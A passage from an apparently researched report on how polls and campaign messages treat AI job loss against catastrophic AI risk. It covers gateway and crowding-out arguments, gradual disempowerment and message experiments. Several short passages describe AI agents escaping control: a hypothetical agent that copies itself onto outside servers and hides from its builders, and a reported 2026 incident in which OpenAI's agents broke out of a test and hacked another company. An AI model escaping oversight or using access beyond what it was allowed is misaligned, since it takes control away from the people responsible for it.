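People can cite the first row to show that extinction worries more people than job loss, or the last row to show the opposite. Concern is unlikely to have fallen from 63 to 33 percent between mid-September and October, so much of the gap between those two polls must come from whether "moderate" answers are counted.

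The Yahoo/YouGov answers also show that people hold some of these views loosely. Sixty-one percent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63 percent thought it likely that AI would become so intellectually advanced that humans could no longer control it. These shares total 124 percent, so at least 24 percent of respondents called both likely, although the statements describe nearly opposite futures. Some people tend to agree with any plausible statement in a poll.

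### Why people who expect extinction still rank AI low

In The Argument's survey, 27 percent of voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. Jain reports that 25 percent held the first view without ranking AI as important. That leaves about 2 percent who did both. The share of voters who ranked AI in their top two was therefore:

- among those who thought extinction likely: 2 ÷ 27 ≈ 7 percent
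- among everyone else: (6 − 2) ÷ (100 − 27) ≈ 5 percent

Rounding alone could account for most of that difference. Voters who believed that AI will probably end humanity were about as likely as other voters to treat AI as a leading issue.

Blue Rose's ranking looks similar. In early 2026 AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance more than any other issue over the previous year. People in Seismic's five countries also considered AI a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

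Part of the explanation is that survey respondents can call any number of things likely or worrying but can name only two top issues, and may already have chosen prices and health care. Timing also matters, because people can support a precaution against something they don't expect soon. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of American adults favored an immediate pause on advanced AI until someone proves it safe, yet few of them thought that AI as capable as human experts would quickly lead to superhuman AI. Others may think voters can do nothing about the risk.

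Polls that rank voters' top issues probably understate worry about AI job loss more than worry about losing control of AI. A paralegal who fears that software will replace her may name unemployment or the cost of living as her top issue, and her answer then isn't counted as concern about AI. Someone afraid of losing control of AI can express that fear only by choosing AI, since no other item on the usual lists covers it. AI's low rank is therefore better evidence that few voters prioritize loss of control than that few prioritize AI's effect on jobs.

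AI may not remain a low priority for voters. Jain compares it with abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls had shown that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but they gave little indication of how much it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The Argument's survey offers some support for this comparison, since voters opposed banning automation in most industries but supported bans in software engineering and manufacturing, which Jain's article calls the two most exposed to AI. Concern about loss of control could rise in the same way, though the event that triggered it might be a disaster.

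### Prompted and open questions

A prompted question names a concern and asks respondents about it, while an open question, such as "What is the most important problem facing the country?", requires them to name one themselves.

The sociologists Howard Schuman and Jacqueline Scott measured the difference in a 1987 study. When they asked Americans the open question, only about 2 percent named the energy shortage, the quality of public schools, legalized abortion or pollution. When they gave another group those four problems as a list, with the option of naming something else, about 60 percent picked one of the four. The list reminded people of problems they cared about but would not have raised themselves.

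Nearly all the figures on loss of control, and most of those on jobs, come from prompted questions. Rating scales add to the problem. Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people asked to rate items one at a time tend to give many of them high scores, which makes it hard to tell which matters most. Their own message test made people choose rather than rate.

Internet searches give a rough measure of what people think about without being asked. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low even after prominent researchers and executives signed a 2023 public warning about extinction. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when the press reported on suicides linked to chatbots. Search counts can miss people who read or talk about a subject without looking it up, and these counts predate the events of 2026.

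### Whether the same people hold both worries

The most direct evidence would be a cross-tabulation showing what share of people worry about loss of control among those who fear AI job losses and among those who don't.

In a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that people who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were more likely to want the government to restrict it. In September, CBS News reported that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of the technology. Neither result establishes that people who expect job losses are also more worried about loss of control. Those who want restrictions may simply want to protect jobs, and "other aspects" covers much more than loss of control.

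The overall totals don't show how many people saw a high risk of both. In the ABC poll, 65 percent saw a high risk of job losses and 33 percent a high risk of extinction. These add up to less than 100 percent, so the two groups may not overlap at all, but everyone who saw a high risk of extinction may also have seen a high risk of job losses.

Most Americans distrust AI companies' motives and believe the companies want to replace workers. In a May 2026 survey, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults what AI companies were trying to encourage. Seventy-eight percent said replacing human workers, and 78 percent said giving the companies more power, so at least 56 percent must have said both (78 + 78 − 100).

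That suspicion could make worry about jobs and worry about control go together even if neither affected the other. Suppose half the public distrusts the AI industry. In that half, 80 percent worry about jobs and 60 percent about control. In the trusting half, 40 percent worry about jobs and 20 percent about control. Within each half, people who worry about jobs are no more likely than their neighbors to worry about control. The share of the whole public with both worries is

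0.5 × (0.8 × 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.2) = 0.28

Overall, 60 percent of people worry about jobs and 28 percent worry about both jobs and control, so 47 percent of those who worry about jobs also worry about control (0.28 ÷ 0.60). Of the 40 percent who don't worry about jobs, 30 percent worry about control ((0.40 − 0.28) ÷ 0.40). A pollster would find a 17-point gap, which a supporter of the gateway claim might cite. But a campaign that made more people afraid for their jobs would leave worry about control unchanged unless it also made them distrust the industry.

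The numbers in this example are invented, but people who distrust one use of AI do seem more likely to distrust others. In CBS News's March survey, people who wouldn't want AI to manage their finances or drive their taxi were also more likely to oppose the military's use of it to analyze intelligence.

A correlation could also have other sources. People who agree with most statements a pollster reads out will report both worries. The influence could also run the other way, because someone who already expects superintelligence will probably expect it to do most people's jobs. A pollster could reduce the effect of distrust by comparing people who trust the industry equally, but that would not rule out the other two explanations.

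## Arguments that job-loss concern leads toward or away from catastrophic risk

The gateway claim is that fear for jobs leads people to worry about losing control of AI, and the crowding-out claim is that it distracts them from that worry. Each rests on several premises, some much easier to defend than others.

### The gateway claim as four premises

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, suggests that worries about work, surveillance and children could get the risk of human extinction from AI onto the political agenda. It describes a March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the AI race that drew a couple of hundred people at most, some with signs that few outsiders would understand. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said of people with more everyday worries about AI, "It doesn't mean that they don't believe in Skynet."

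The claim depends on four premises:

1. Many people already fear what AI will do to jobs.
2. AI that could replace most workers is also AI that people could lose control of.
3. People who fear for jobs accept that connection once someone explains it.
4. Some of the same policies would reduce both dangers.

Polls largely support the first premise, although workers worry much less about their own jobs than about jobs in general. The other three premises are harder to establish.

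### Displacement without loss of control, and the reverse

Two imaginary cases help test the link between replacing workers and losing control of AI. In one, a translation system does exactly what its owners ask and shuts down when told to, but it is so cheap and accurate that nearly every commercial translator loses their job. In the other, an experimental AI agent copies itself onto outside servers and hides from the company that built it. No one loses a job, because the agent does no work that people were paid to do.

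Either harm can therefore occur without the other. A reader of the Transformer article made much the same objection to its statement that loss of control is a "natural extension" of job displacement. The reader wrote that loss of control involves an AI acting against its overseers, whereas unemployment is a problem for governments to manage.

The objection is right about a single occupation, but the premise concerns AI that could replace most workers. PauseAI, an international group that wants to halt development of the most dangerous AI, has a campaign page called *AI is not just coming for your job* that quotes OpenAI's goal of building "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". A system that could do a project manager's job would have to make plans, use company accounts and get around obstacles without supervision. Those abilities would also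 help it evade its overseers. They don't show that it would try to, so a campaigner would still have to explain why such a system might turn on its owners.

Economics also gives a reason to distinguish job loss from catastrophic risk. Many retired people live well without jobs, and in principle a whole population could too if it owned enough land and capital and everyone respected its property. The threat to its survival would come from an AI that took what it wanted, or from owners of AI who refused to share.

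### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) connects job loss to catastrophe more directly. It argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, culture and government without any AI rebelling, and that the replacement of human labor would be central to that loss.

Their argument starts with why institutions serve people. People influence institutions openly, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and also without trying, because economies and governments need their work. Labor receives around 60 percent of American national income, and consumer spending, funded largely by wages, makes up around 70 percent of the economy. Companies make what people want because people have money to spend, which most of them earn because companies need their labor.

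If AI replaced workers, most income would no longer go to them, and companies would have less reason to produce what workers want. Unions would lose their leverage because employers could replace strikers with software. A government funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to represent citizens whose labor it no longer taxed. David Krueger, a co-author, summarized the argument in People's World's *Is AI's brave new world unsafe for workers and humanity?*: "labor doesn't just give you money, it gives you power."

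Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to drive the process, with companies that insist on close human oversight losing business to companies that hand decisions to AI. People would also stop training for work they expected AI to take, which would make employers more dependent on it. The companies that gained could spend their profits on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which would make the change harder to reverse.

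An income guarantee would not solve this problem. In the milder version of the scenario, people stay comfortable through government payments or shares in companies, while AI systems make more and more of the decisions about what the economy produces. In the harsher version, AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become unaffordable. The payments would also depend on a government that no longer needed the people receiving them.

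Political scientists have long made a related argument about oil states, where rulers who can live on oil revenue have less need to bargain with taxpayers. Norway, the usual counterexample, was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Strong institutions may therefore survive the loss of that bargain, though Norway's government still depends on Norwegians to run its schools, courts and army.

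Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that such scenarios leave out conflict. He notes that their feedback only makes things worse, as if people would watch their influence disappear without organizing to stop it. Unions have already won strikes and contracts over AI, which supports his objection. Kulveit and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that resistance in one area is hard to sustain when companies are gaining power in the others. Their reply is plausible for a society that has already automated most work, but less convincing for the years before that, when workers can still strike.

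Jedlička's point complicates the gateway claim. If displaced workers are likely to fight back, fear of job loss is politically valuable, but gradual disempowerment is also less likely.

An obedient translation system that eliminated one occupation would barely reduce humanity's influence, but thousands of obedient systems that together eliminated most occupations could take that influence away. Kulveit and colleagues therefore say that making individual systems follow their designers' intentions is not enough, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing this outcome. In their argument, job loss is part of a catastrophic danger, but a different one from an AI that escapes its overseers.

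### Putting work first in AI safety research

Hazra, Majumder and Chakrabarty (2025), in *Position*, cite that argument to conclude that while AI safety researchers concentrate on misuse and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future), "the greatest immediate risk" may be the disruption of workers' agency and economic dignity. They also cite research that found 21 percent fewer online job posts for writing and coding after ChatGPT appeared.

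Hazra and colleagues recommend support for displaced workers, promotion of workers' interests, open training data with royalties for creators, better detection of AI-generated content, and broad participation in policymaking. All of these could become law without limiting a new model's capabilities or making it easier to control. People who see job-loss concern as a gateway to concern about catastrophic risk could still use the paper as proof that labor and safety belong together. Hazra and colleagues also call existing safety priorities "pressing," so they aren't asking researchers to abandon them, but a researcher who followed their advice would have less time to work on loss of control.

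### Whether worried workers accept the connection

John Sherman, who runs a nonprofit that explains extinction risk to the public, told Transformer that campaigners have to "take side roads to get to the destination". He imagines an Ohio family: the father worries about AI at his office, a data center is being built behind the school, and the daughter wants to leave college for construction work. He thinks a movement should actively reach out to all of these people.

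One argument for starting with issues such as job loss is that extinction works badly as an opening message. Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that talking directly about the most severe risks will build the movement that safety policy needs. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 essay by a technology founder, summarizes the psychological barriers they identified. People avoid thinking about their own deaths, they find it hard to imagine very rapid change, and a story in which everyone dies gives them nobody to rescue. But the same barriers would also make it harder to move people from job loss to extinction later.

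A PauseAI organizer gave up the gateway view after about a year of thinking it over. The organizer had expected people who supported a pause for any reason to become concerned about extinction, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to accept the moral case. But when PauseAI persuaded the organizers of a Facebook group of 80,000 artists opposed to generative AI to share its material, nobody took it up. Media campaigns about copyright also got little attention. The organizer concluded that everything PauseAI did should center on extinction, even when a protest was about something narrower, such as a company's broken safety commitments.

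PauseAI's failed attempt to recruit artists is useful evidence, but more about recruitment than persuasion. The artists never joined, so PauseAI could not find out whether they would have changed their minds about extinction. Copyright is also a narrower grievance than losing a job, and the attempt came before the heavy coverage of AI dangers in 2026.

PauseAI's newer campaign page is a compromise between the jobs message and the extinction message. It opens with "AI is coming for your job", then covers automated decisions about loans and bail, followed by a warning that researchers don't know how to keep advanced AI under control and that the result could be human extinction. The warning comes within a few hundred words of the opening, so people who come only for the jobs message will at least see it. PauseAI asks for a pause until developers prove to independent evaluators that their systems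 are safe. Its chapters are collecting workers' stories and seeking coalitions with unions.

*One year of PauseAI UK* says that convincing the public to worry is not the British campaign group's main strength, and that the group will grow mainly because of progress in AI. It adds that focusing on future risks attracts people who already worry about them. If that is right, advances in AI may lead people to fear losing control of it even if they never worried about jobs. Only experiments and long-running surveys can show how often worry about job loss leads to worry about catastrophic risk.

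### A ban that needs no change of mind

Sterri and Peder Skjelbred, both philosophers, argue in *Automation and Its Discontents* that a labor movement could reduce catastrophic risk even if none of its members believed in that risk. They want a lasting international ban on frontier AI research. They reject waiting for AI accidents to alarm the public, because companies could dismiss a small accident as a fixable glitch and a large one might come too late. They think mass unemployment would be harder to dismiss. Angry workers, they say, could organize across borders and force governments to freeze AI at a level that no longer threatens employment, which would protect humanity as a side effect.

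This version depends on the speed of automation rather than on the premise that is hardest to defend, that worried workers will accept the argument about control. Sterri and Skjelbred think workers will unite only if automation arrives as a sudden shock. If it comes slowly, governments can placate workers with small concessions, and people who lose their jobs may blame themselves for failing to learn new skills.

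Their reasoning implies that the strategy may require opposing basic incomes, job protections and taxes on AI in the short run, because these policies reduce the harm to workers. "Workers need to feel the pain to rise to the occasion," they write. They concede that this is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could also produce authoritarian governments or increase the number of skilled people willing to misuse AI.

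They also consider the objection that the backlash will come too late, because AI could become dangerous long before employers adopt it widely. They answer that developers need investors, and investors need to see products that make money, so widespread automation should come first. The events of 2026 are evidence against this. OpenAI's agents escaped and carried out their hack while unemployment was still near 4 percent. The agents did not threaten humanity's survival, but the incident showed that a serious failure of control can happen well before mass job loss.

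### The crowding-out claim

The argument that job-loss concern leads away from catastrophic risk also rests on three premises, each of which could be false even if the others are true: attention and political effort are limited, governments can relieve job loss without acting on frontier AI, and people recruited through one concern may feel misled when they discover the other.

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that a popular movement would have to draw on fears about jobs, the environment and inequality, and that those fears would then take it over. Road-safety campaigners can count deaths and switch from seat belts to speed limits when the data supports it, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall, so leaders would struggle to keep members focused on it. Lawmakers could meanwhile satisfy a public that wants "AI regulation" with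 rules that do little for safety.

The gateway and the takeover could happen together, as an invented example shows. Suppose an appeal about extinction recruits 2 of every 100 people who hear it, and an appeal about jobs recruits 20. If more than 10 percent of the jobs recruits come to worry about extinction, the jobs appeal produces more people with that concern than the extinction appeal does. At 15 percent, it produces 3 instead of 2. But the other 17 recruits care only about jobs, and they would easily win any vote on what the group should demand. A campaigner who wants more people to worry about extinction would choose the jobs appeal, but one who wants the group to stay focused on extinction might not.

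Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* raises a similar doubt, noting how little connects Hollywood writers on strike, neighbors protesting a data center and researchers who study existential risk. Supporters of a broad movement reply that extinction gets little public attention anyway, so there is little to lose. It already ranked last among the public's AI concerns in the Seismic Foundation's polling, as the earlier Transformer article points out. McCoy argues that Congress will legislate on AI anyway and that a safety movement without allies will be left out. The point about public attention is a good reply about voters, but it is weaker about the small number of experts and legislative staff who already work on loss of control, since a large new campaign could take up their time.

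In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, PauseAI leaders da Rui and Fournes list drift, capture and a reputation for opposing technology among the ways their movement could fail. PauseAI requires chapters to follow a common charter, can withdraw a chapter's right to use its name, and keeps its distance from general hostility to AI. These measures should help, but keeping the message narrow also turns away some of the people a jobs message would attract.

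Leicht recommends separate groups, including labor groups, each with a narrow constituency and cause. He thinks that a union should warn about layoffs because its members face them, and that a campaign about extinction risk should leave the subject to unions.

### The honesty objection

A person who joins a campaign to save jobs may later learn that its leaders care mainly about human extinction. Even if the campaign never lied, the recruit could reasonably feel used. Opponents would readily publicize the difference between the campaign's message and its leaders' motives, and Leicht thinks the damage would spread beyond the campaign. He argues that public opposition helped defeat the federal moratorium on state AI laws in 2025 because senators believed the opposition was genuine. If safety groups had organized it, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured.

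Emphasizing one of several sincere concerns is ordinary politics, and unions do it when they cite road safety to argue for truck drivers. The objection to doing so is much stronger when a campaigner hides a purpose that would change the listener's mind. PauseAI avoids this by openly stating its demand and its fear of extinction on its page. Sherman also told Transformer that extinction is his primary concern.

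Campaigners who warn about job loss can fairly be judged by whether they would support help for workers that did nothing for their own cause. Someone who warns about layoffs and also backs longer unemployment benefits meets this test. Sterri and Skjelbred describe a strategy that does not, because it treats such benefits as an obstacle. They suggest that some activists might speed up automation while others build alliances with the workers it harms, and they admit that the plan could defeat itself if it became public. A union that learned of it would have good reason to end the alliance.

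### Five remedies and two cases

Applying particular remedies to the translation system and the escaped agent makes it easier to judge whether job loss and catastrophic risk call for the same policies.

| Remedy | Obedient system that eliminates translators' jobs | Uncontrolled agent that eliminates no jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Layoff notice | Gives translators time to look for other work | Nothing to report |
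| Income guarantee | Replaces their pay, but not their work | No effect |
| Human sign-off | Keeps some of them employed as reviewers | Blocks only actions the agent cannot take without approval |
| Model testing | The system passes | Could reveal the danger early, if someone acts on the result |
| Pause on more advanced AI | No effect on a system already in use | No effect on an agent already loose, but prevents more capable ones |

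Advance notice of layoffs and income guarantees help only the translators. This supports the claim that concern about job loss crowds out concern about catastrophic risk, since a government could adopt both policies and satisfy many worried voters without changing frontier AI development.

Model testing has the opposite weakness, because it can miss job loss. *The Human Utility Factor* (2026) points out that a system can pass every assessment under the European Union's AI Act, and satisfy every control in the main US risk-management framework, and still displace workers on a large scale. Testers look for dangerous behavior, and the translation system has none. Testing also needs secure conditions, as the escape of OpenAI's agents showed.

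Human sign-off comes closest to both protecting jobs and reducing catastrophic risk. Requiring a person to approve each legal translation preserves some work, and requiring a person to approve an AI agent's access to outside servers could stop it from escaping. But these rules apply to different people, and a law establishing the first would not bring about the second. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that people could keep up with the speed, scale and complexity of AI labor, in which case reviewers would keep their jobs but have little control.

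*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* raises the possibility of more overlap than this. Britain's Online Safety Act grew from concern about children into a broad system of oversight for online platforms, and the essay suggests that rules on testing and incident reporting could expand in the same way. Its author calls the overlap with frontier risk the essay's "least proven claim." The example is encouraging for campaigns about children and chatbots, which object to how a product behaves. Layoffs are an employer's decision, so it is hard to see how complaints about them would lead to inspections of AI models.

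A pause is the only one of the five remedies that would limit both future job losses and future loss of control over AI. It would do little for people who have already lost their jobs, and the two groups supporting it would disagree about when to end it. PauseAI would lift the pause once independent evaluators were satisfied that the systems were safe. Interpreters and editors whose jobs were threatened by a new translation system would want the pause to continue even if that system was obedient and passed every test.

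## Experiments on which AI messages persuade

Advocates, pollsters and academics have tested messages about AI on thousands of Americans. In one test, warnings about jobs ranked well above warnings about human extinction. In another, populist videos about AI raised support for Democrats. But researchers' warnings that AI could soon replace most workers did not increase support for retraining, a basic income or limits on automation.

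These results can all be right, because finding a message compelling, changing a vote and supporting a policy are separate outcomes. A Republican in Ohio might pick a warning about AI layoffs as the best of four messages, vote for the same senator as before, and still oppose a tax on automation.

### How maximum difference scaling works

Maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, measures which of several messages people prefer. Respondents see a few messages at a time and pick the most and least compelling, so they can't rate them all highly.

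Suppose, as an invented example, that a question shows these four messages:

- A: AI could take your job.
- B: Chatbots are harming children.
- C: AI is making billionaires richer.
- D: AI could wipe out humanity.

Someone who picks A as the most compelling of four messages and D as the least has ranked five of the six pairs. A beats B, C and D, and B and C both beat D, so only the order of B and C is unknown. Later questions show different sets of four, so researchers can compare a long list of messages without anyone ranking it all.

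The simplest way to score a message is to subtract the number of times people picked it as least compelling from the number of times they picked it as most compelling, then divide by the number of times they saw it. If 1,000 people answered the question above, the results might look like this:

| Message | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: jobs | 450 | 100 | +0.35 |
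| B: children | 300 | 150 | +0.15 |
| C: billionaires | 150 | 250 | −0.10 |
| D: extinction | 100 | 500 | −0.40 |

The scores always add up to zero because every answer includes one best message and one worst. A negative score therefore means that a message did worse than average for the list, not that people disliked it.

### Seismic's test of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans online for the Seismic Foundation on October 20 and 21, 2025, to find which messages about AI would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each showing four randomly chosen messages, and so saw each message about three times.

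Messages about jobs scored highest on average, and messages about existential risk scored lowest. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Trippenbach and colleagues think inflation and living costs probably strengthened the jobs result.

The paper's abstract overstates the result by calling existential risk the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics". The theme came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, who were less hostile to it than older people.

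Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle overall and appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. A campaigner who wants conservatives to take catastrophic risk seriously might do better to start with weapons than with extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that tension abroad raised these scores, and the test ran just before Netflix released *A House of Dynamite*, a film about a nuclear attack.

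The paper concludes that a message's theme matters more than its style, but the mental health results show that a single message can also matter a good deal. One of the three mental health messages read, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without it, the theme's average would have been about zero, the middle of the scale. With only three messages per theme, it is hard to tell whether a subject is unpopular or its messages were badly written.

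Messages about jobs did well, but the focus groups suggest a limit to their political effect. Participants cared deeply about jobs, yet rarely saw the risk to their own work as a reason for political action. Many thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way may find a warning about jobs compelling and respond by retraining instead of acting politically.

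Some focus-group participants in the segment Seismic calls "Tech-Positive Urbanites" talked about losing control. People in this segment are mostly educated white-collar workers, use AI heavily and worry about its effect on their jobs. The participants quoted in the paper complained about exploitation and rich people chasing "dollar signs", so they seem to have meant control over their own economic lives. Their comments are therefore weak evidence that worry about jobs leads to worry about AI escaping human control.

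### Why the lowest-ranked message may still work

Seismic's test had no control group of people who saw no message, so its ranking can't show how much any message changed people's behavior. In another invented example, ten in every hundred people would sign a petition without reading any message. The table shows how many would sign after reading each message in two possible scenarios.

| Message read | Signers per 100, first world | Signers per 100, second world |
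|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Jobs | 30 | 10 |
| Children | 28 | 9 |
| Billionaires | 24 | 8 |
| Extinction | 20 | 7 |

In the first world, the extinction message doubles the number of signatures. In the second, even the jobs message has no effect, and the others make people less likely to sign. A MaxDiff test would rank the four messages in the same order in both worlds if people accurately judged which message would move them most. Trippenbach and colleagues showed only that people preferred other themes, so they go too far in concluding that existential risk is not an effective theme for engaging the public.

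That is still useful to a campaign that can afford only one advertisement, but less useful to an organization looking for a small number of committed volunteers. In the first invented example, 100 of 1,000 people found the extinction message the most compelling of the four, and 500 found it the least compelling. A group that needed 50 volunteers might care more about the 100 than the 500.

Respondents also were not told what the petition would demand. Someone moved by a jobs message might sign a petition for longer unemployment benefits but not one for safety tests on new AI models. And respondents only predicted what would move them to act, without having to sign anything.

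Trippenbach and colleagues work for organizations with a stake in the answer. Two of the four are at Seismic, which wants to mobilize the public on AI risk. The others are at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. These affiliations don't make the figures wrong, and a group worried about AI catastrophe had no obvious reason to want extinction to come last. But they argue at length that talking about extinction doesn't work, and could have written weaker extinction messages without intending to. A better test would have supporters of each theme write its messages, and include a control group.

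### Videos that raised support for Democrats

The Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research estimated a different outcome, how much each video it tested increased support for Democrats. Its March 2026 report on AI and affordability includes combined results from survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos, conducted between January 2025 and March 2026. The videos resembled ordinary social media posts and influencers' clips. Those in a category called "AI-specific populism" increased support for Democrats more than videos on other topics.

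Measuring an increase requires a baseline, so this method avoids the main weakness of a ranking. The firm published one script as an example. It begins, "Within 5 years, AI is projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs," and warns that big companies could fire everyone and keep the profits. It then presents an "American Stability Plan" with three promises:

- A new job for anyone who loses theirs to AI, with income protected up to $250,000
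- Free, high-quality health care for the family
- Protection against losing their home, for anyone willing to work

Corporations and billionaires who profit from AI would pay for the plan. The script accuses opponents of working "for the bots".

Researchers can't tell from this script alone which part persuades people. Viewers may be responding to fear of AI, anger at billionaires, or the offer of free health care, which was popular long before ChatGPT. To find out, a researcher could show some people the promises without any mention of AI, and others the warning about AI without the promises.

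The results also provide little evidence about policy views. A viewer might move toward the Democrats because the speaker sounds angry on workers' behalf, without supporting a job guarantee. And since the firm measured support for Democrats, the experiments don't show whether a Republican such as Hawley would gain as much from a populist message. A message that works by moving votes to one party could also hurt an alliance between the two.

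Effects measured in a survey can also fade quickly. In 2006, political scientists worked with Texas governor Rick Perry's campaign to randomize where and when its television ads ran. The ads raised support for Perry substantially, but most of the gain disappeared within about a week. The effect of watching a video about AI once in a survey may not last any longer, although a campaign could show the video repeatedly.

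### ITIF's objection to the 75 percent claim

ITIF, the think tank partly funded by technology companies, objects most strongly to the script's opening claim. It says the 75 percent figure has "no credible empirical basis" and that mainstream economic research produces nothing close to it. The United States has about 160 million payroll jobs, so losing 75 percent would mean losing 120 million in five years. Even the Sanders staff report estimated nearly 100 million over ten years. ITIF accuses Blue Rose of "optimizing disinformation" by testing how well a false claim moves voters.

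ITIF is right about the number, and that would be a good reason for a candidate not to use the script. The error doesn't cast doubt on the measurement, because an experiment can accurately record the effect of a false statement. But the effect may not last in a campaign, where opponents and reporters would attack the claim as soon as a candidate made it, whereas nobody contradicts a video during a survey. A version with a defensible figure might work just as well, and testing one would show whether the exaggeration makes the message more persuasive.

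ITIF also complains that Blue Rose primes people with loaded language about a "rigged" economy and confuses anxiety about prices with anxiety about AI. The loaded language is a more serious problem for the firm's polls than for its experiments. If viewers and non-viewers answer the same loaded questions, the wording affects both groups, and the difference between them still reflects the video. The second complaint applies to the videos, because a script about AI that promises free health care may win over people who are mainly worried about medical bills.

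A defender of Blue Rose could answer that the firm was open about what it measured, and that parties of all kinds test their advertisements. ITIF accepts that people's economic insecurity is real, but it would rather have asked about how poorly governments help displaced workers find new jobs.

### Warnings dated 2026, 2030 and 2060

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested on 2,440 American adults whether a threat to jobs moves people more if it is close, as many campaigners assume. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes the experiment, which predates Amodei's forecast about entry-level office jobs by more than a year.

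Menon and Zhang randomly divided participants into four groups. Three groups read that experts expected AI to be able to replace workers ranging from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses. The predicted year was 2026 for one group, 2030 for another and 2060 for the third. The control group received no date. Participants then estimated when AI would take over their own and other people's jobs, said how worried they were, and rated several policies.

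According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), warnings with shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three groups that read a warning were more concerned than the control group about unemployment caused by technology, but their policy preferences were no different.

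Only the 2060 warning significantly increased worry on its own. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found a distant date more believable than an imminent one. That is possible, but the 2026 warning could have had almost the same effect and narrowly missed statistical significance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. On a yes-or-no question, two groups of that size would have to differ by about 6 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant, so smaller effects could easily have gone undetected.

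The lack of movement on policy fits earlier work. The Berkman Klein Center's *no rage against machines* (2019) summarizes three experiments in which Zhang made people more aware of workplace automation. This did not increase their support for policies to prepare workers for automation or reduce their opposition to globalization. That suits populist conservatives, who can warn about AI without giving up their case against trade.

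Some of these policies may have had little room to gain support. Retraining is so popular in polls that a warning can hardly make it more popular. This doesn't explain the result for a basic income, which is much more divisive.

The content of the warnings may also explain why they had so little effect. Menon and Zhang's participants read a forecast that blamed no one and proposed no remedy. The Blue Rose script names a problem, blames corporations for it, condemns their greed and offers a remedy, which are the four parts of a complete frame in Entman's account. A forecast alone might raise worry without telling people what to do about it. The two studies can't confirm this because they measured different outcomes, but a researcher could test it by adding a culprit and a remedy to the 2030 warning.

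The experiment dates from 2024, and its results may be out of date. A warning about 2026 may have sounded absurd then, and few participants would have known anyone who had lost a job to AI. Since then, employers have openly blamed AI for large layoffs, and the share of Americans who expect fewer jobs has risen. People might respond more strongly to such a warning today, or they might have heard so many that one more makes no difference.

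### Advice to avoid warnings altogether

The nonprofit FrameWorks Institute advises advocacy groups on how to talk about social problems. Its *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) draws on research with 8,255 people, of whom 7,867 took part in three online survey experiments between July 2022 and March 2023. In the experiments, some participants read a short message for at least 30 seconds and then answered questions. A control group answered the questions without reading a message, which makes the design stronger than Seismic's.

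The experiments tested messages about bias, corporate power and regulation, so they don't show how people respond to warnings about jobs or extinction. One message compared AI to an echo that repeats society's biases and the interests of powerful people. Participants given this message scored 6.5 percent higher than the control group on understanding that AI-generated content can be biased and harmful. A version that mentioned bias but not power raised scores by only 1.75 percent. Messages explaining that people choose the data, design the systems and interpret the results made participants roughly 4 to 6 percent less likely to think AI can work without humans.

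These are modest changes in what people believe about AI, measured immediately after they read about it. The surveys also asked about policies, such as letting people sue companies whose AI harms them. The FrameWorks Institute's August 2026 guide for advocates, *Communicating the Social Implications of AI*, says that talking about power increases support for regulation. But the graphs published to back up its recommendations cover only beliefs, not support for policies. The main report's evidence on solutions comes from interviews, in which people who read about power talked more about regulation and transparency.

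The FrameWorks Institute advises against portraying AI as an "autonomous force that threatens humanity, jobs, and social life". It thinks fear of replacement at work and fear of a machine takeover both come from seeing AI as the opponent of humans, and warns that this view can crowd out an understanding of how AI amplifies human bias. It recommends that advocates instead define AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, and add that AI isn't conscious. In interviews and focus groups, this seemed to reassure people who had thought AI might take over.

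The evidence for that reassurance is much weaker than 8,255 participants would suggest. The focus groups had 36 people in all, and the experiments didn't ask about extinction or loss of control. FrameWorks counts lower fear of a takeover as a success because it wants people to think about injustice instead, but a campaigner worried about loss of control would count it as a failure.

Its reassurance is also less convincing than it was when the experiments ended in March 2023. People still design and deploy AI systems, and companies can be held responsible for what those systems do. But in 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a controlled test and hacked another company, and none of the participants had heard of AI agents doing that.

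## Experiments on whether one AI concern raises or lowers another

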